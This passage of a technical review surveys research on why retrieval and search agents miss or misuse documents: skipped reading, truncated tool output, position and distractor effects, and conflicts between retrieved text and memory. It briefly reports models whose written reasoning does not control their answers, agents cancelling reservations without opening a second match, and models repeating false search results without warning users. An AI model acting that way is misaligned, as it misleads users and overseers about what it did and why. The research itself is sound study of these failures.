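The stricter prompt reduced skipping on all three sets but raised accuracy only on MuSiQue. The gain there was 3.2 points, close to the 2.6 (0.174 × 14.9) expected if every extra reading helped as much as an enforced one. So on MuSiQue the instruction seems to have worked when the model followed it, but the model still skipped reading on almost half of the questions.

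On the other two sets, the same calculation predicts gains of only 1.4 and 1.1 points, which would be easy to miss in 1,000 questions. The 2.8-point loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA is harder to explain this way and suggests that the stricter wording had some other drawback.

The rejection message gives nearly the same instruction, but it arrives just after the model has tried to skip the reading, and the software rejects any answer until the model complies. The experiment can't separate the effect of the timing from the effect of blocking the answer. It also tested only one stricter wording on one small model at its lowest effort setting, so it doesn't show that instructions to read generally fail.

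### Pasting in the text instead

Roh and Han tested whether the rule works simply because it puts more text in the context. In their variant, when the agent answered without reading, the software added the full text of the top-ranked passage to the conversation as if the user had sent it. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue. The variant did worse than the rule on all three datasets.

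Part of the shortfall came from how the agent received the text. One HotpotQA question asks whether Steel Venom or Wicked Twister is farther north. Under the rule, the agent read a passage and correctly answered Wicked Twister. When the software pasted in the same passage, the model thanked the user for the additional context, asked whether it should re-evaluate, and never gave an answer. On 53 HotpotQA questions, the agent was right under the rule and wrong with pasted text, and 21 of those wrong answers contained conversational replies like this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the software pasted in text 0.76 times per question, although the agent had originally skipped reading on only 26.4% of questions, so some runs were probably interrupted several times.

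A follow-up on 500 MuSiQue questions reduced this awkwardness by presenting the text as the result of a reading action the agent had never taken. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points over the original agent, compared with 4.4 points for text presented as a user's message and 8.2 points for the rule.

Roh and Han suggest that the remaining 3.0 points come from the agent's own decision to read. They say this explanation best fits their controls but don't claim to have proved it. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 2.4 to 8.8 points for the disguised text and 4.6 to 11.6 for the rule.

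More simply, the benefit may come from letting the model choose a better passage, in which case the act of requesting it adds nothing. The software always pasted in the top-ranked passage, whereas an agent that had to read under the rule chose that passage only half of the time. An agent might, for example, open the third result because its snippet looks more promising.

### More deliberation, and larger models

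At medium effort, GPT-5 mini usually read without being forced to, and the rule stopped helping. On 100 questions from each set, the rule did not change accuracy on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 points on MuSiQue. The loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA came from the ten-step limit. With the rule, the share of runs that reached the limit rose from 15% to 35%, and all eight answers that changed from right to wrong came from runs that reached it. A higher limit might remove the harm, but the rule would still bring little gain.

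Raising the effort improved accuracy much more than adding the rule did. Medium effort without the rule reached 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1% on the full sets, while minimal effort with the rule reached 82.8%, 69.7% and 43.6%. The rule therefore makes most sense where cost or speed keeps effort low. A developer can check whether it is worth adding by counting how often the agent searches and then answers without reading what it found, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

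Giving a model room to reason can make it read less. Roh and Han ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden reasoning. With the budget, the share of answers given without reading rose by 5.7 points on HotpotQA, 24.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 42.6 on MuSiQue, and the model lost a net 44, 67 and 73 correct answers out of 1,000. In one case it had to name the genus of the virus behind a set of symptoms. It read a passage and correctly answered Flavivirus without the budget, but with the budget it searched once, read nothing and only restated the symptoms. Skipped reading explains only about half of the newly wrong answers on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the others were cut off by a limit on output length.

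The opposite happened with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents act on incomplete search results. The researchers gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search returned one reservation and a count showing that two matched, and the agent could see the other with one more call. Raising gpt-oss-120b from low to high reasoning effort increased the share of runs in which it looked at the other record from under 10% to over 90%.

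Zhao and colleagues also found that 36 earlier agents carried out the request in 54% of runs when the search counted the second record without listing it, compared with 20% when it listed both. The agents rarely went ahead after opening the second record, but did so in about three quarters of the runs where they left it unopened. The same study gives the best evidence on current models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the counted record every time and never acted as if there were only one.

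These models still depended on a sign that something was missing. When the search returned only the first match and gave no count, they carried out the request in 93 to 100% of runs. Adding a note that other reservations might also match cut this to between 3 and 14%, but the note made them almost as hesitant when there was only one reservation. A returns-policy snippet that ends after the 30-day rule gives no such sign either. The shop could label its snippets as incomplete, but the agent might then hesitate over simple questions.

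Enforced reading can't help much if a model makes poor use of what it reads, which is the problem with the smallest models. Roh and Han tried the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 questions per test. Only one of seven tests showed a gain clearly above zero, 6.0 points for the 3-billion model on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same model gave a wrong answer after too little reading on 78.0% of questions, yet the rule added only 1.5 points.

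When search snippets are long, opening few documents can be a sign of good selection. The six agents that Liu and colleagues tested on *BrowseComp-Plus* made a median of 14 to 33 searches per question and opened one to three documents, but their search tool showed up to 512 tokens of each result. The more accurate agents opened fewer than two documents per question on average, and roughly 80% or more of those were relevant. Tongyi DeepResearch opened 3.8, and about half were relevant. The experiments with the reading rule used five-sentence snippets and Wikipedia questions, so their gains may not carry over to search tools that show more.

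### Results cut short or moved out of the prompt

Agents also leave text unread when a tool returns only part of its output. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When a result was too long, the software returned the first part and let the agent ask for the next, but no agent ever did. The finding comes from a single system, and the two outside sets of logs they obtained do not confirm it. The agents may also have already had what they needed, so the finding alone does not show that any answer suffered.

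It does mean that a developer should not count on the agent to fetch the rest. Petrova and colleagues also tested how much the order within the first part matters by asking five models to pick the file relevant to a software problem from a list. Putting the right file first in about 70% of cases instead of 50% changed accuracy by −2.8 to +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models could find the file anywhere in the list, as long as the list included it.

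Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found similar behaviour with text the agent had already seen. When a run grew long, their software replaced old tool results with short placeholders and moved the originals to storage, from which the model could recall them. In 36 of 64 experimental settings, no agent ever recalled anything. Making the text recoverable did not improve accuracy over deleting it. The models may rarely have needed the text, but when a task depends on an old detail, such as the shop's audio exception, a recall tool is weak protection against losing it.

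### Reading a substitute for the source

An agent can also skip the source and read something else. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use PHREEQC, a simulator of chemical reactions in water, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator writes a long report and, if the agent asks, also writes selected values with more digits to a second file. The software either pasted the report into the prompt or gave the agent a table of contents from which it could open sections.

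When given the table of contents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs and mostly answered from their own file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in only about 10%. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read its file, truncated the number to 2.750 instead of rounding it, and chose a wrong option. A rule that only counts reads would have accepted this answer because the agent had read a file.

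The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check what each agent had computed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the pasted report as with only the table of contents, but they answered with it less often when they had only the table of contents. To isolate the effect, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued each run both ways. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

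They then tried two new versions of the instructions. One told the agent to round correctly. The other named the report as the authoritative source, explained that it printed values at the precision of the answer options, and told the agent not to answer from its own files. In a third set-up, they added no instruction and pasted in any report short enough to fit.

| Set-up | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: correct | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: correct |
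|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of contents only | 48.7% | 53.8% | 57.0% | 63.3% |
| Instruction to round | 45.9% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 59.5% |
| Instruction naming the report | 1.6% | 61.7% | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| Report pasted in if it fits | 1.1% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 67.9% |

The rounding instruction addressed the visible mistake but changed little. The agents still chose the truncated number in about 70% of the cases where rounding and truncating led to different options. Naming the report almost eliminated skipping, and when the agents then saw the right value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time.

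This instruction succeeded where Roh and Han's stricter prompt mostly failed. It specified which file to read and why, whereas the stricter prompt required only that the agent read some supporting passage. The software also repeated the instruction with every simulation result, but it repeated the rounding instruction just as often, so repetition alone does not explain the success. The two studies also used different models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one wording on three GPT models. Their task had one authoritative report, known in advance. A shop can likewise name its current returns policy in a prompt, but a developer whose agent searches a large collection usually can't know beforehand which document will contain the answer.

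## Missing the answer in a long or crowded context

An agent that opens the right document can still miss the sentence it needs. In the headphones example, the exception for opened audio goods is one sentence among thousands of words, and the model may answer without using it.

The risk of missing the answer depends on where the sentence containing it appears, how much text surrounds it, and how much of that text resembles it. Researchers call a retrieved passage a distractor if it resembles the answer's source but does not answer the question. These factors change together in a real run, because an agent that searches more collects more text and more distractors, and its earlier results end up in the middle of the context. Several recent experiments change one factor at a time.

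### How attention divides over the text

Each time a language model produces a token, it draws on the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The model computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Write *s* for the score of the evidence and *s*ⱼ for the score of any other token. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the share of attention that the evidence receives as

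*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)), summed over the other tokens.

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in attention share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence scores 10 points higher than each unrelated token. A thousand unrelated tokens together then weigh 1,000 × exp(−10), or about 0.05 times as much as the evidence, so the evidence gets 96% of the attention. With ten thousand unrelated tokens, it still gets 69%. But a single token that scores half a point below the evidence weighs 0.61 times as much, and adding it to the thousand unrelated tokens cuts the evidence's share from 96% to 61%. The 14-day sentence in the outdated returns policy is a near-copy of the evidence and competes with it in this way.

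A real model computes these attention shares separately in many units called attention heads. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured the scores in the small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that do most to retrieve facts from the context. The evidence scored 7 to 10 points higher than repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 points higher than distractors, which are passages on the same topic that lack the answer. On average, a distractor token received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token.

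The number of distractors also matters, because each one is another chance for a high score. In the model that Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, accuracy falls to a base rate, such as guessing, once any distractor's score passes a threshold. If each distractor has a 1% chance of passing it, the chance that none does is 90% with 10 distractors and 37% with 100. They prove that the evidence's lead in score has to grow roughly with √(log *N*) to keep accuracy up, where *N* is the number of distractors that seriously compete, not the number of tokens. Their proof assumes a single retrieval step with independent, normally distributed scores, and they present it as a stress test, not an account of every failure.

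### Position in the context

Nelson Liu and colleagues described the best-known position effect in 2023, in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They gave models a question and a list of ten or more documents. One contained the answer, and the rest were search results that matched the question but lacked the answer. They moved the document with the answer through the list and measured accuracy at each position. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points in the middle, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*.

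*Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang et al., 2024) reports that attention favours the beginning and end of the context, whatever the text there contains. The models attended to relevant text in the middle, but text at the ends eventually distracted them. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) traces the pattern to training. Tasks that require recall over long distances favour the beginning of the text, tasks that depend mostly on recent text favour the end, and models trained on both develop a U-shaped preference for both ends.

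Later work found that the pattern depends on the model and on the other documents. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, tested every position in lists of only five or ten documents. Position made a significant difference to the three larger models, Llama 2 7B, Solar 10.7B and Mixtral 8x7B, when the other documents were distractors but not when they were random. With five documents, moving the right one from first to last place lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% among distractors and by 1.16% among random documents. The same move raised Mixtral's score by 6.81% among distractors. On one set of multi-hop questions, Llama 2 did best when the right document was in the middle.

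TinyLlama, the smallest model at 1.1 billion parameters, was sensitive to position even among random documents. When it answered correctly, the right document usually received the most attention, wherever it appeared, but when it answered wrongly, the first document usually did. Hutter and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as proof of the cause, because researchers disagree about how far attention explains a model's output.

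Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, put the right one at each of five positions, and asked 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions when run without extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
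| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the models still did better with the right document at the start or end, but the effect was far smaller than the 20 points measured in 2023. Some of the remaining difference is noise, because the best and worst of five measurements on 500 questions would differ by a point or two even if position had no effect. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy was nearly the same at every position.

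These gaps may understate the problem for a search agent, because the other 19 documents were random, and position affected Hutter and colleagues' larger models least in that condition. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) may also understate it. The paper found no loss in the middle for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a window of over a million tokens, but the questions were simple and each asked about a single fact.

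If a model does have a position effect, a developer can put the documents in a better order. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes a method that measures how much attention a model gives to each position, then puts the documents with the highest relevance scores in the positions that get the most attention. The method depends on the relevance scores being accurate. The shop's two policies have nearly the same score, so the method could put the outdated one in the best position. It also suits a pipeline better than an agent, because an agent's search results accumulate in the order they arrive, and rearranging them would stop the server from reusing earlier computation.

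### Length without distractors

The strongest case that length itself is harmful comes from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put the information needed for a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. They separately tested whether the model could recite the information and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

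They also used blank space, which contains nothing distracting, as the filler. In one example, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly restated that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not work out x3.

The blank space affected the larger commercial models very differently. On multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point, Gemini lost 3.9 and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 and Gemini gained 6.2. Claude 3.5 scored only 14.6% on the multiple-choice questions, which had four options. Random guessing would get 25%, so it probably often failed to choose an option at all. Such a failure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a long returns policy.

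Du and colleagues tried to rule out distraction by hiding the filler from the model's attention while numbering the positions as if it were there, and accuracy still fell. Liu disputes that this shows length itself is harmful. In Liu's test, the context contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code in 96 to 99% of trials. With the same filler hidden, it did so in only 48 to 54%. Hiding the filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which does not occur in training, so the gap may be what lowers accuracy.

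Liu's result is about looking up a fact, and reasoning may be more fragile. On multiple-choice questions, adding 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same small model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered it from 59.1% to 36.0%. The kind of filler matters, and the contexts that agents build contain neither blank space nor random numbers.

### Distractors and contradictions

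Liu then filled the same space with sentences in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for some noun. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Almost all the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested scored 97 to 100% without such a contradiction and 25 to 52% with at least one. Codes for other nouns did little harm at those lengths. Longer contexts always contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show what effect codes for other nouns would have there on their own.

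But if one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, the text offers no way to tell which is correct, and even a perfect reader could only guess. Much of the loss therefore comes from insufficient context, which better reading could not fix.

The share of attention that the evidence received predicted the errors. Across 126,473 trials, it accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in each model's loss, compared with 2 to 8% for context length. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance hardly declined until the share fell to about 0.35, and then the model failed abruptly. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

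Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used sets of 20 real passages in which only the gold passage contained the correct answer. They kept the length almost constant and changed only how closely the other 19 passages resembled the question. The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the official one.

| Context | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
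|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Gold passage and 19 distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Gold passage, 4 distractors and 15 less similar passages | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Replacing most of the distractors recovered only 6.0 of the 28.0 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost. The Qwen gain was within the range of chance, and it disappeared when passages were 80 words long instead of 50. So the distractors' resemblance to the question explains part of the loss, but most of it remained after the replacement.

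The four distractors left in the context may account for much of the remainder. Gao and colleagues found that the first few distractors cause most of the drop in accuracy. On questions that people had typed into Google, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% with 4,000 tokens of context and 87% with 128,000 tokens when all the surrounding text was filler. Making 10% of that text distractors cut the score to 72.5%, which was 58% of the total loss when all the surrounding text was distractors. The pattern held for most combinations of model and question set, including an 80-billion-parameter model. It follows from the attention formula, because a few high-scoring passages already dominate the sum.

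### Filtering the context

If the first few distractors cause most of the loss in accuracy, removing half of all the distractors should help little. Gao and colleagues tested this with two contexts of about 131,000 tokens. One was 80% distractors and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only distractors. The other had the opposite mix, and they removed only random passages. Accuracy rose equally in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. Below that, accuracy was higher with the first context, as its share of distractors fell to 3%.

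They conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, unless it removes nearly all the distractors. The attention formula alone does not easily explain this. If distractors take almost all the competing attention, removing random passages should not help, yet it helped as much as removing distractors. The random passages may compete for attention more than the repeated filler sentences on which Gao and colleagues measured the scores, or length may do harm that the formula leaves out. Either way, Liu's finding that length does little harm seems not to extend to contexts full of real passages.

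Filtering can also discard the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues show that in their model a filter helps only if this risk is smaller than the gain from having fewer distractors. *Attention Weights as an Indicator* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own attention weights to rank, place and filter documents, and reports that models use the documents better without further training. For the shop, deleting the outdated policy from its collection is simpler, and removes the worst distractor from every future search without risking the loss of the evidence.

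Agents also fill the context with records of their own failed searches. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four large open models whose context windows hold 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Long before the window was full, the models often gave up or returned a wrong answer they described as uncertain. GLM-4.7 did this in 58.2% of runs on one set of hard web questions. Prompting it up to twice to keep searching lowered the rate only to 57.8%.

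Removing old search results from the context worked much better. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, keeping only the results from the latest three turns raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 65.6% to 80.2%. The agent also made almost twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain probably came from finding more evidence rather than reading it better. Harder questions also produce longer runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the giving up is due to length.

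### The small-model study

The highest failure rates come from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), which tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Small models are cheap and can run on a phone or a private server, so developers often want to combine them with retrieval. The study used 1,000 questions, half about single facts and half multi-hop, and 500,000 Wikipedia passages. Each model first answered the questions without documents. A question counted as known to that model if its answer exactly matched the official one, and as unknown otherwise.

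The models then answered again, once with passages from vector search and once in an oracle condition, where the first passage always contained the official answer. The oracle condition covered the 756 questions for which the collection had such a passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Questions | Passages | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | From search | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
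| Unknown | Oracle | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known | From search | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known | Oracle | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

The models failed on 85 to 100% of the questions they could not answer alone, even with a passage containing the answer. Adding passages also made them get wrong 42 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly without passages. The 100% loss is for the smallest model, which had answered only 11 questions correctly. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, oracle passages did not preserve significantly more correct answers than search results did, and Pandey concludes that added text distracts such models whatever its quality.

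Pandey also sorted the 2,588 wrong answers from the oracle condition by type. Depending on the model, 61 to 100% of them had no meaningful overlap with the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3-billion-parameter model replied that it was a large body of water separating the North Sea from the Baltic. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its errors.

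Changing the prompt did not help. On 200 questions with search results, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context, 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, and 9.0% when the passages came after the question as reference material, with no instructions. Without any passages it scored 19.5%. Only about 35% of the questions had a passage containing the answer, but even on those the model did better without the passages. Pandey ran the full prompt comparison only on this model size and not in the oracle condition.

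Several features of the design inflate the failure rates. Exact matching rejects "constructed between 1887 and 1889" when the official answer is "1889", and more lenient scoring would raise the 7-billion model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching can also count a known answer as destroyed when the model has only given it in more words. Pandey also ran the four models in the table in a compressed form. At higher precision, the 8-billion Llama model was still less accurate with search results (16.5 to 17.5%) than without them (24.0%).

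The oracle passages are a bigger problem because Pandey chose them for containing the answer's wording, not for answering the question. The collection holds about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title, so the article that answers a given question is usually missing. Most of the 756 passages therefore probably mention the answer in a context unrelated to the question. For example, a passage can contain Steven Spielberg's name without any information about who directed *Schindler's List*. In such cases the context is not sufficient, and a model that declines to answer, or writes something unrelated to the passage, has not overlooked anything. Leaving out the 15% of passages with the lowest scores changed the results by at most one point, but that wouldn't reveal the problem if most of the passages share it.

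A comparison with the results of Repantis and colleagues supports this reading. In their study, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the official answer 51.5% of the time when given a gold passage that answered the question. With Pandey's oracle passages, the same model scored about 13% across known and unknown questions. The two studies used different questions, so the passages may not explain the whole difference.

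Pandey's summary that retrieval does these models more harm than good applies to ordinary search, but not to oracle passages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, search results raised the score by 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions it could not answer without retrieval and lowered it by 51.2 points on the 18.5% it could, a net loss of about 3 points. With oracle passages, the same calculation gives a net gain of 4 to 5 points for each model with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

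The results are a good reason to test a small model on the shop's own documents before relying on it, but they don't show that large models ignore what they retrieve. GPT-4o in Liu and Zhu's oracle test and GPT-6 Astra in *VELD-QA* both used the right documents well. Pandey extends a trend across four model sizes to suggest that scoring above 50% with oracle passages may require more than 7 billion parameters. But if the passages often lack the answer, the test itself would partly limit the scores, including those of larger models.

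## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training

An agent can open the right document, find the sentence that settles the question and still answer from what it learned in training. In the headphones example, the model may promise a refund because most returns policies in its training text allowed one.

Researchers call a disagreement between retrieved text and parametric memory a knowledge conflict. A conflicting passage answers the question, unlike a distractor, but its answer differs from the one the model would give without the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between passages, like the one between the shop's two policies, and from inconsistencies within memory, where rewording a question changes the model's answer.

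Conflicts are common, especially for small models. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers without tools to the results their tools returned. The two differed in 14.1% of cases for GPT-4o and 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In many of the small model's conflicts, the model was probably wrong and the tool right.

### The substitution experiment

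Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the experiment on which most later work builds. One of their questions asks who the US fought in World War I, and it works as follows:

1. Take a passage that answers the question, here one saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and check that the model answers correctly from it.
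2. Replace every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind, so that the passage now names Taiwan.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage.
4. Count how often the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

The memorization ratio is *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ), where *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ is the share of substitutes. If a model gave the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio would be 20/70, or about 29%.

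Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, after training it to answer questions from passages. It seldom gave the substitute answer more than half of the time. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the share of original answers among original and substitute answers combined rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

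Changing only the name in a passage leaves the rest pointing to the old answer, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that this can also damage the grammar. A reader has good reason to doubt a passage that names London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore wrote the false passages from scratch. They asked eight models each question without any passage and recorded each model's answer and the background information it gave in support. They discarded cases where a model changed its answer after seeing its own background information, because its original answer was not stable. Then they had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer.

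The models mostly resisted clumsy substitutions but followed coherent passages that contradicted their memory. When they were given only two such passages, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. When one passage supported the model's memory and the other contradicted it, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The model had written the supporting passage itself, so familiar wording may explain part of the preference.

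Newer models also follow a single contradicting statement. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all adopted it at least 97% of the time. Without it, they answered only 46 to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often had no correct memory to override. A bare sentence before a question also reads like a premise the user wants the model to accept.

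### Which source controlled the answer

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term context compliance for cases where retrieved text controls the answer even though it conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. The final answer shows which of the two it agrees with, but not why. If a passage contains the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that answers "no" may have rejected the claim, ignored the passage or repeated what it remembered.

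In their harshest test, the only passage given for each of 500 questions stated a popular misconception, and standard RAG answered 15.0% correctly. They did not ask these questions without the passage, so we can't tell how many the model got wrong because of the misconceptions.

Another prompt makes the model write out the answer the passage implies, its own answer, whether the two conflict, and which premise is at fault, before resolving the conflict. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. With the unaltered passages, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, so the prompt also made the model less likely to rely on correct text.

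The written reasoning did not always control the answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models barely changed. A model's stated reason for choosing a source may therefore be unreliable evidence of what produced its answer.

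### What makes a model keep its answer

In some models, facts that appeared often in training are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata had each model answer a question, then showed it a false sentence presented as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of questions about popular ones, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. The difference was nearly the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both kinds of subject.

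Popularity may matter less than how often a fact changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that changeable and disputed facts were the hardest to override with text. Those are also the facts for which a model most needs retrieval. But later evidence from search agents points the other way, because models followed false results more often when a fact changed quickly. The studies used different questions and measures, and neither settles the matter.

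The plausibility of the false text has a clearer effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. They counted how often each model repeated it.

| False answer in the search results | Example, for the German chancellor | Share of runs in which the model repeated it |
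|---|---|---|
| Once correct, or easily confused with the right answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% |
| Invented | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% |

Larger models generally repeated plausible false answers less often, and reasoning before answering also reduced these errors. Among questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly without search, false search results led it to drop the correct answer 75.2% of the time without reasoning and 38.5% with it.

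Earlier work identified some attention heads that promote a model's memory and others that promote the context. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so altering one of them does not reliably make the model favour memory or context.

### Search results that displace a right answer

Yang and colleagues found that plausible false search results displaced 56.4% of the answers that models got right without the tool (the override rate). All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false results. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, lost 33.3 to 40.0% of their correct answers on a smaller set of questions.

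Some models repeated false information even when their reasoning noted a conflict. When the larger Qwen3 reasoning model repeated a false search result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of runs and the correct answer in 28.5%. Across search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers containing false content included a warning to the user.

Tests that paste text into the prompt may not predict how an agent treats the same text when a tool returns it. Six models adopted false calculator outputs in 40.2% of runs when a tool returned them, but in 3.8% when the same outputs were pasted in as retrieved context. For search results, the adoption rate was slightly higher with pasted text.

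Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found similar damage from real searches. They gave Qwen3-8B search and other tools for 198 graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9%, or about ten fewer correct answers. In one case they describe, the model had learned an item's correct identifier, but the search returned a different one, which the agent used to calculate a wrong answer.

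In another case, the search found nothing useful and the agent gave no answer, although it could have answered correctly from memory. The agent treats the lack of a result as evidence against what it knows, so the effect is similar to that of a knowledge conflict, even though no retrieved text contradicts what the model learned.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model falls back on its own correct answer when a tool returns an error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had answered 162 questions correctly without a tool. It fell back on its correct answer only 9% of the time when the tool reported that the service was unavailable, and 35% of the time when the tool reported a permission error.

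The model also gave more wrong answers after the second message. On the 378 questions it had answered wrongly without a tool, it abstained 90% of the time after the first message and 54% after the second. Its answers from memory were wrong more than twice as often as they were right, so some caution was justified.

### When a model should follow the text

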